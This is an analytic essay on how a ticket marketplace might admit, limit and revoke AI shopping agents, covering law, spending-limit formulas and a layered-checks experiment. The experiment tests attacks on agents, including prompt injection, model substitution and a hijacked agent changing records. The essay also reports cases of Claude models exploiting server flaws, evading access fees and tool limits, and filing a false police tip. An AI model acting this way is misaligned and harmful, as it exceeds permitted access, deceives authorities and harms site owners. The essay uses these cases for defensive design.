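Suppose a customer wants two seats for $184. They could ask a well-known company's cloud agent to buy them, or use an assistant in their own browser. The seats and the price are the same, but the marketplace's position is different:

| | Cloud agent | Assistant in the customer's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Computer that contacts the marketplace | The operator's | The customer's |
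| Who accesses the marketplace under the CFAA | Unsettled, but possibly the operator | The customer, if the assistant works like Comet's |
| Who may have broken the marketplace's terms | The customer, and the operator if it accepted them | The customer, and the developer if it accepted them |
| Technical blocking | Easy if the agent signs its requests | Difficult |

The argument for exclusion is somewhat stronger against the cloud agent, because the operator's computers contact the marketplace directly and the operator may store customers' passwords. Muse, for example, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says it keeps them in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. If the concern is the cost of this one purchase,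 however, the two agents may be equally cheap to serve.

The delegation argument applies equally to both agents, because the customer made the same choice each time and an agent is still a tool when it runs on a rented computer. Goldman mentions a copyright case that supports this view. Cablevision offered a remote recording service, and the court held that its users made the recordings because they pressed the button. A court could reason similarly about someone who tells a cloud agent which seats to buy.

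But a customer who gives an agent a vague goal is less directly involved in what it does. For example, a cloud agent might watch a site for three weeks, decide that prices have reached their lowest point and buy while the customer is asleep. Cooley suggests that the company that provides an agent might count as accessing a site if it has greater control over the agent or if its servers contact the site directly. The same could apply to an assistant in the customer's browser if it acted independently enough.

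For now, the law gives developers a reason to run agents on customers' own devices, because operators of signed cloud agents face more legal risk. Platforms also have the most trouble recognising agents that run on customers' devices, and can block signed cloud agents more easily.

### Refusing a rival's agent

A platform may refuse an outside agent because the agent competes with its own. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). In May 2026, while the appeal was pending, Amazon began putting a new assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar by default (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026).

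Amazon also earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot. An agent that goes straight to a product may never show its user the sponsored listings. Amazon has complained that outside agents bypass its store's personalisation and so give customers worse recommendations. Bypassing it also weakens Amazon's influence over what customers buy. The e-commerce consultant Scot Wingo told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be the internet's "front door" and not just its "back end".

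In its public defence, Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This argument goes further than its complaint that Meta's Muse didn't identify itself. Meta could resolve that complaint by signing every request, but Amazon could still refuse to admit Muse if the restaurant comparison holds.

A platform can have both a commercial motive and a real security concern, so it helps to look at how it treats agents in practice. If the ticket marketplace lets its own agent buy seats but refuses every outside agent, it should be able to name a risk that only outside agents pose. For example, it knows what its own agent is running and can stop it immediately. A rival that offered good evidence of what its agent was running, and that the agent could be stopped immediately, would have a strong case for admission. If the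 marketplace still refused, or let the rival search only after its own agent had taken the best seats, competition would be a more likely explanation than security.

US antitrust law generally lets a business choose whom to deal with, but gives less freedom to a company with monopoly power. A small marketplace could therefore refuse a rival's agent with less legal risk than a dominant one could, and its customers could more easily go elsewhere. Companies that keep lists of verified bots raise a similar concern, because refusing to list an agent can affect its access to many sites.

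### European rules

In banking, European law already gives customers something close to a right to delegate. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks to let licensed payment services use a customer's online account if the customer consents, and banks can't insist on a contract with the service first. A bank that has objective evidence of fraud or unauthorised access may refuse the service.

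Online shops have no general duty of this kind. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give customers' data to third parties that those customers authorise. An agent could use this data to learn what a customer has bought before, but it isn't clear that the right to data includes a right to place orders. Site owners in Europe can also restrict automated visitors by contract. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a price comparison site that had taken flight data from Ryanair's website. It held that EU database law doesn't prevent a site owner from limiting such use by contract, even if the data has no copyright or database protection.

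### The AI AGENT Act

A bill drafted in the US Senate would create the right that the delegation argument depends on if an agent is more than a tool. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would let users of large platforms appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post or manage settings for them. The user must expressly authorise the agent and limit what it may do, and must be able to revoke its authority.

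Platforms would have to provide interfaces for these agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. They could limit the number of requests or charge for heavy use, but only in reasonable proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. A platform that connects its own agent would have to offer competing agents an equivalent interface, which addresses the competition concern.

Agent providers would take on duties in return:

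- They must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.
- Their agents must protect users' data and not use it for advertising.
- The agents must not benefit themselves at the user's expense, and must act with reasonable care.
- They must keep records of their actions and show them to the user on request.
- They may hand work to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission.

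A provider could begin registration with its own statement that it meets the requirements. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the statement, and the draft doesn't make clear whether the agent could operate in the meantime. The definition of a provider also includes people who run agents only for themselves, so a fan running OpenClaw on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before using this right of access.

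A platform could refuse an agent if the agent's provider hadn't registered, if the customer had withdrawn consent, or if the agent repeatedly helped with fraud or malicious activity. It could also set necessary security and privacy standards. If it refused an agent under those standards, it would have to report the refusal to the FTC, tell the provider the reason, and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. It could keep the agent out during that time. The provider could appeal to the FTC.

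The bill's status is unclear. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Warner introduced it, but the published text is labelled a discussion draft and has blanks for the bill number and committee name. It was written for the Congress that ends in January 2027, so if it doesn't pass before then, Warner would have to introduce it in the next one.

The draft would cover the ticket marketplace only if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the previous year. Even then, the marketplace could keep its limit of four tickets per customer, because the draft gives an agent no greater access than its user has.

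## Deciding how much an agent may do

A platform that is free to refuse an agent can also admit it for some purposes and not others. A ticket marketplace might let a stranger's agent look at seats but not buy them. This makes admission a choice between grades of permission:

| Grade | What the agent may do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search events and compare prices | Overloading the site |
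| Post | List tickets, change prices, leave reviews | Fake listings and false reviews |
| Transact up to a limit | Buy or sell up to a set value | Losses up to that value |
| Transact freely | Buy or sell whatever its principal allows | Losses with no cap set by the marketplace |

The risk usually grows from one row to the next, although a false review can do more harm than a $20 purchase. The marketplace can also give one agent different grades for different actions. A pricing agent, for example, could be allowed to change its own seller's prices but not to buy anything.

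Customers can also set their own limits. In August, Cloudflare (2026) announced wallets that will let agents pay for content and online services within "clear safety guardrails". A wallet limit protects the customer's money, but the marketplace bears different losses, so it needs a separate limit.

### A spending limit from the fee and the risk

Suppose the marketplace earns a $3 fee on each sale. Let *x* be the value of the tickets and *q* the probability that the agent causes an unrecoverable loss of that value. For example, the marketplace might pay the seller, only for the buyer's bank to reverse the payment after somebody has used the tickets. The marketplace then loses *x* and earns no fee. It should allow the sale if the fee it expects to earn is larger than the loss it expects to bear:

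(1 − *q*) × 3 > *q* × *x*

Solving for *x* gives the largest sale worth allowing:

*x* < 3 × (1 − *q*) / *q*

At *q* = 2%, the limit is 3 × 0.98 / 0.02 = $147. At *q* = 0.2%, it is $1,497. These limits are low for agents this reliable because one lost sale of $147 cancels the fees from 49 good ones.

The formula treats *q* as fixed, but a thief would rather steal $1,497 than $147, so raising the limit may attract thieves and increase *q*. The marketplace should raise limits in steps and measure losses again after each increase. The limit also has to apply to the total of an agent's unsettled orders. Otherwise, a thief with a $147 limit could place twenty $147 orders in a minute.

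If a concert will sell out anyway, the marketplace loses no money by refusing an agent, because someone else will buy the seats and pay the fee. It can therefore prefer the buyers with the lowest *q*.

The formula also counts only the marketplace's own money. A reseller whose 500 agents all pay in full has a *q* close to zero, so the formula gives the marketplace no reason to limit them. The marketplace needs the cap of four tickets per customer as a separate rule, for the sake of other fans.

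### How identity, bonds and undo periods change the limit

Identity evidence can raise the limit in two ways. If the marketplace's records show that agents with a certain kind of evidence cause fewer losses, the marketplace can use a lower *q* for them. It may also be able to recover money from a known operator. If it recovers half of each loss on average, the limit at *q* = 2% doubles to $294. At first, a valid signature from an unfamiliar web address doesn't help the marketplace lower *q* or recover money.

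A bond raises the limit. With the $76 bond calculated earlier to deter false identities, the marketplace could allow sales up to $147 + $76 = $223 if it can always claim the bond after a loss. If it can prove misconduct only half the time, the limit is $185. The bond may also lower *q*, because the operator could lose the money.

An undo period gives the marketplace time to cancel a bad sale. It could keep new tickets in the buyer's account for a day before anyone can transfer or use them. If this stops a share *u* of losses, the limit becomes:

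*x* < 3 × (1 − *q*) / (*q* × (1 − *u*))

| Measure, at *q* = 2% | Limit |
|---|---|
| None | $147 |
| $76 bond, always claimable | $223 |
| Recovery of half of each loss | $294 |
| Undo period that stops 90% of losses | $1,470 |
| The same undo period and the bond | $1,546 |

The undo period raises the limit slightly less than cutting *q* to 0.2% does, because the marketplace earns no fee on a sale it cancels. But an undo period doesn't help an hour before the doors open, so the limit for last-minute purchases would fall back to $147 or $223.

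### Where an estimate of *q* could come from

The best source of data on an agent's loss rate is the marketplace's own sales. An agent with no losses so far might still be risky. By the rule of three, a simple statistical approximation, an agent that has completed *n* sales without a loss probably has a true loss rate below 3/*n*. An agent with a higher rate would have less than about a 5% chance of completing that many sales without a loss.

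Putting *q* = 3/*n* into the formula gives a limit of *n* − 3 dollars. After 150 sales without a loss, an agent could make purchases of up to $147, and after 1,500, up to $1,497. The limit grows by a dollar per sale because the fee is $3, and a $6 fee would double the limit.

The marketplace can count a sale as free of loss only once the buyer's bank can no longer reverse the payment, which may take months. It could learn faster by pooling the records of all the agents one company runs. Pooling works less well if the company's customers give their agents very different instructions.

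Operators have data too, but it may measure something else. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, and found three cases in which Claude had compromised another organisation's real systems. Using this rate of about 1 in 47,000 as *q* would give a spending limit of about $141,000, but this would be absurd because the review counted break-ins during cybersecurity tests, not bad purchases. The rate also depends on the test setup. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

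### An experiment with layered checks

Estimates can also come from simulated attacks. Viet Nguyen and Mohammad Husain, of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, tested a combination of checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (November 2026). They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that handled student records. The organisations used different agent software but had agreed to recognise one another's certificates, as a marketplace and its approved resellers might.

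ATI has five layers. The researchers added the four that can block an action one at a time and measured how often the system stopped 14 kinds of attack:

| Layer added | What it checks | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the model may still refuse | 43% |
| Identity | Whether the request carries a valid signature | 49% |
| Trust | Whether a partner organisation vouches for the signer | 61% |
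| Attestation | Whether the model, tools and instructions are the approved ones | 76% |
| Policy | Whether the agent may take this particular action | 84% |

The fifth layer, accountability, blocks nothing. It keeps a signed log of the agents' actions and flags suspicious combinations for review.

The policy layer enforces graded permission, so an agent from another organisation may read records but not change them. In one attack, an agent from one organisation told another organisation's agent to mark a student as graduated. Without ATI, the second agent saved the change. With ATI, the request passed the identity, trust and attestation checks, but the policy layer blocked the change when the agent tried to write to the database. Across all trials of this attack, adding the policy layer raised the share stopped from 16% to 71%.

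Most of the improvement was against attacks that a particular layer targets. For example, attestation raised the share of model substitutions that ATI stopped from 0% to 100%. The layers made little difference to prompt injections, of which the system stopped 51% with no layers and 52% with all four. It stopped only 32% of attempts to combine private data from two offices, because honest work across offices looks identical. The log flagged these attempts for review. The checks didn't reduce the success rate of ordinary tasks, which was 91% without ATI and 92% with it. They took about 174 microseconds per request.

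These percentages describe what happens once an attack is under way, so the marketplace also needs to know how often attacks occur to calculate *q*. If 1% of orders were attacked, and every successful attack cost the full value of the order, the improvement from 43% to 84% would cut *q* from 0.57% to 0.16% and raise the limit from $523 to $1,872. If all those attacks were prompt injections, the limit would rise only from $609 to $622.

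Nguyen and Husain ran each attack 75 times, with five models, five wordings and three repetitions. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are much weaker than those available in late 2026. Results varied greatly by model. Two never resisted the prompt injection, while another resisted it 93% of the time. Four of the five models that judged the results were also being tested, and the judges may have scored empty replies in some early trials. Results for attacks that no layer targets moved by 10 to 25 percentage points between stages, so small differences mean little.

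For three attacks, the researchers ran only the stages that mattered and inferred the rest. Among the other 11, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40% to 80%. The simulation also ran as a single program, which relied on its own report of what each agent was running. A dishonest operator could falsify such a report.

### Identity and intent

*Intent, Not Identity* (Vicki Reyzelman, 2026), an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, criticises reliance on the identity systems being built for agents on the web. It argues that these systems will show a site who is requesting access, but not whether to grant it.

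One reason, according to TinyFish, is that an operator can use the same key for its own crawler and for a service that carries out tasks for thousands of unrelated people. Both produce valid signatures, so a site can't tell whether the operator is acting for itself or for someone else.

The criticism is right about what a signature proves, but a marketplace can benefit from knowing an agent's operator without knowing the agent's intentions. It can keep a record of the operator's past sales to help estimate *q*, and it may have someone to bill after a loss. Good intentions wouldn't be enough anyway, because an agent can cause harm that nobody intended.

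Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such cases. In this report of 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken four kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form;
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data;
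- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the cases came from tests and internal use, not from customers' shopping agents. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. A marketplace therefore can't use the report to estimate *q*.

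The sensitive form was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" when it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the investigators.

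A signed request would have shown the police which company to call, but it wouldn't have prevented the tip. The site could have prevented it by letting agents read pages but not submit forms, provided it recognised the visitor as an agent. Asking every visitor to confirm by phone would catch more agents, but it might discourage witnesses who want to stay anonymous. Asking for confirmation is less of a problem for a ticket marketplace, because its customers already have accounts.

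### Loosemore's answer for public services

Loosemore suggests how public services can act without knowing an agent's intentions, or even whether a visitor is an agent. If an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service should check the evidence and keep a record. Either way, the service should put safeguards on high-stakes actions, such as a spending cap, a fresh "are you sure?", a receipt and a way to undo the action.

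For agents that identify themselves, Loosemore recommends three checks on every consequential request:

1. Does the operator's signature verify?
2. Does the person's permission cover this exact action, and is it still in force?
3. Is the action within the service's own limits?

If the request passes all three checks, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt. If it fails any, the service refuses and gives a reason. The third check matters most when somebody has hijacked an agent, because the agent's signature and permission may still be valid.

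The same limits therefore have to apply to everyone. On the ticket marketplace, people who buy their own tickets would also sometimes have to confirm an expensive order.

The formula for ticket sales doesn't suit a public service. A council earns no fee from a housing application and usually can't use a high expected loss as a reason to turn someone away. It could instead base an agent's limits on how easily it can reverse each action. An agent might be allowed to fill in a benefits application and save it as a draft, but only the person could submit it or end a tenancy. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show how signed instructions, restricted payments and records could fit together, but doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing.

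Limits on individual actions also don't control the total number of actions. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. Each objection might be legitimate and within every limit, but the municipality still has to answer them all. Loosemore accepts that these checks won't solve that problem, which so far comes mainly from people using AI rather than from agents acting alone.

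### Probation, confirmation and receipts

An agent on probation starts with few permissions and gains more as it completes sales, because a waiting period alone does little to stop dishonest agents. Under the *n* − 3 rule, a new agent has no spending allowance, so it needs another way to begin. It could place orders that its bond fully covers, or buy tickets that stay locked until the payment is final.

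A dishonest operator might behave well until the limit is high enough to make stealing worthwhile. By the time an agent has earned a $147 limit, however, the marketplace has collected $450 in fees from its 150 sales. If the agent then steals $147, the marketplace is still $303 ahead. This holds only if the limit covers all the agent's unsettled orders and the earlier sales are final. The marketplace should also lower the limit if it learns that the operator has changed the agent's model or instructions.

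With fresh confirmation, the platform asks the customer to approve a particular action just before it happens. The request should go to a phone or another device that the agent doesn't control. If it appears in the customer's browser, an agent working there could click "yes" itself.

Suppose a phone prompt stops 80% of bad orders but makes 5% of honest customers give up. At *q* = 2%, the marketplace loses about 15 cents in expected fees per order and avoids an expected loss of 1.6% of the order's value, so the prompt saves money on any order above about $9. A higher threshold may be better because people who are prompted for every purchase may stop reading the prompts. A pricing agent that makes hundreds of changes a day would need confirmation only for unusual ones, such as a 50% price cut.

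A receipt tells the customer what the agent did, under which permission, and how to challenge it. The marketplace should send it to an address the customer gave earlier, because a hijacked agent could hide a receipt sent only to the agent. Receipts also make undo periods more effective, since customers can't cancel a purchase they don't know about.

Receipts can also reveal gaps in a platform's own records. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, altering an entry in the signed log breaks the chain connecting the entries, but deleting the latest entries goes unnoticed. A customer with a signed receipt for a purchase missing from the log could prove that the log is incomplete.

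### Revocation and its delays

Before a revocation can help, someone has to discover the problem, tell whoever can act on it, and make the revocation take effect. In the Philadelphia case, the model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police after another nine days. Instant revocation would not have helped during those 81 days, because the police didn't know there was anything to revoke.

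The marketplace can block an agent on its own servers as soon as it finds a problem, without waiting for the operator to delete the agent's key. Other platforms may go on accepting that key until their saved copies expire. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has a similar gap. Each organisation keeps its own list of revoked agents, and the researchers didn't build a way to distribute the lists or measure how long recovery from a stolen key would take. They did test a check that applies once an organisation has cut off a compromised partner. With the check, the system stopped 93% of attacks involving such a partner, up from 37%.

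A cap on unsettled orders limits the financial damage no matter how long detection takes. Posts need a cap too, because an agent allowed 20 reviews a day could post 1,440 in 72 days. The marketplace might therefore allow reviews only after completed purchases.

The marketplace should also revoke only as much access as it must to stop the harm. If one customer behind a shared agent is abusive, it should block only that customer. If an operator's key may have been stolen, the marketplace has to suspend purchases through that operator, but it could still let the operator's agents search. Once the operator has a new key, the marketplace can restore the agents' permissions without making every customer start again.

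### Appeals by excluded operators

Any of these checks can shut out an honest operator. The marketplace would lose about $3,000 a month by wrongly excluding a company that brings it 1,000 monthly sales, but only $6 by excluding a fan who wants to sell two tickets through a homemade agent. Because it has less reason to correct the second mistake, small operators need an appeals process that doesn't depend on how valuable they are to the marketplace.

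A fair process would tell the operator which check failed, accept new evidence and set a deadline for a reply. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review it. The marketplace may have to withhold details that would help a fraudster evade detection, but it can still say whether the problem was an invalid signature, an expired permission or unusual behaviour. During the review, it could limit the agent to read-only access, unless the agent's reading caused the problem.

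An appeal to the marketplace may not help if the marketplace based its decision on another company's list of verified bots. The marketplace should be able to override such a list for its own site. Otherwise, it would have to send the operator back to the company that rejected it.

Visitors that a detector wrongly flags as bots need a quicker remedy. Rescorla and Barnes describe proposals under which a site restricts traffic that looks automated unless the sender authenticates. An honest agent could then regain access immediately by authenticating, and a human customer should be able to use a phone prompt instead. Rescorla and Barnes warn, however, that identifying every bot could harm the open web.

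### Decisions for the four arrivals

The marketplace could set these starting permissions and change them as it learns more. The amounts are based on the values of *q* used above, which the marketplace's records would need to support.

| Arrival | Decision | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Signed shopping agent from a well-known company | Let it search, and buy up to $1,497 per customer with proof of the customer's permission. Keep the four-ticket cap and set a separate cap on the company's total unsettled orders. | The company has a long sales record (*q* = 0.2%) and the marketplace can bill it. One fault could affect many customers at once, so the total needs its own cap. |
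| Assistant in a customer's own browser | Give it the customer's usual permissions. Ask for phone confirmation of expensive or unusual orders, and send a receipt. | The marketplace can't reliably tell the assistant from the customer, so the same limits must apply to both. |
| Unknown seller's pricing agent | Let it list tickets and change its own seller's prices within a range that the seller confirms. Pay the seller only after buyers have got into the concert. | The seller has no record and may not hold the tickets. Delaying payment lets the marketplace refund buyers without losing its own money. |
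| 500 agents with new keys | Let them search under a shared request limit. For tonight's sale, require a $76 bond from each, or a personhood credential and a $46 bond. Apply one four-ticket cap to any group that appears to share an owner, until its members show that they are separate people. | They could belong to 500 fans or one reseller. They may all pay in full, so the main risk is to other fans' chances of getting tickets, and a spending limit wouldn't reduce it. |
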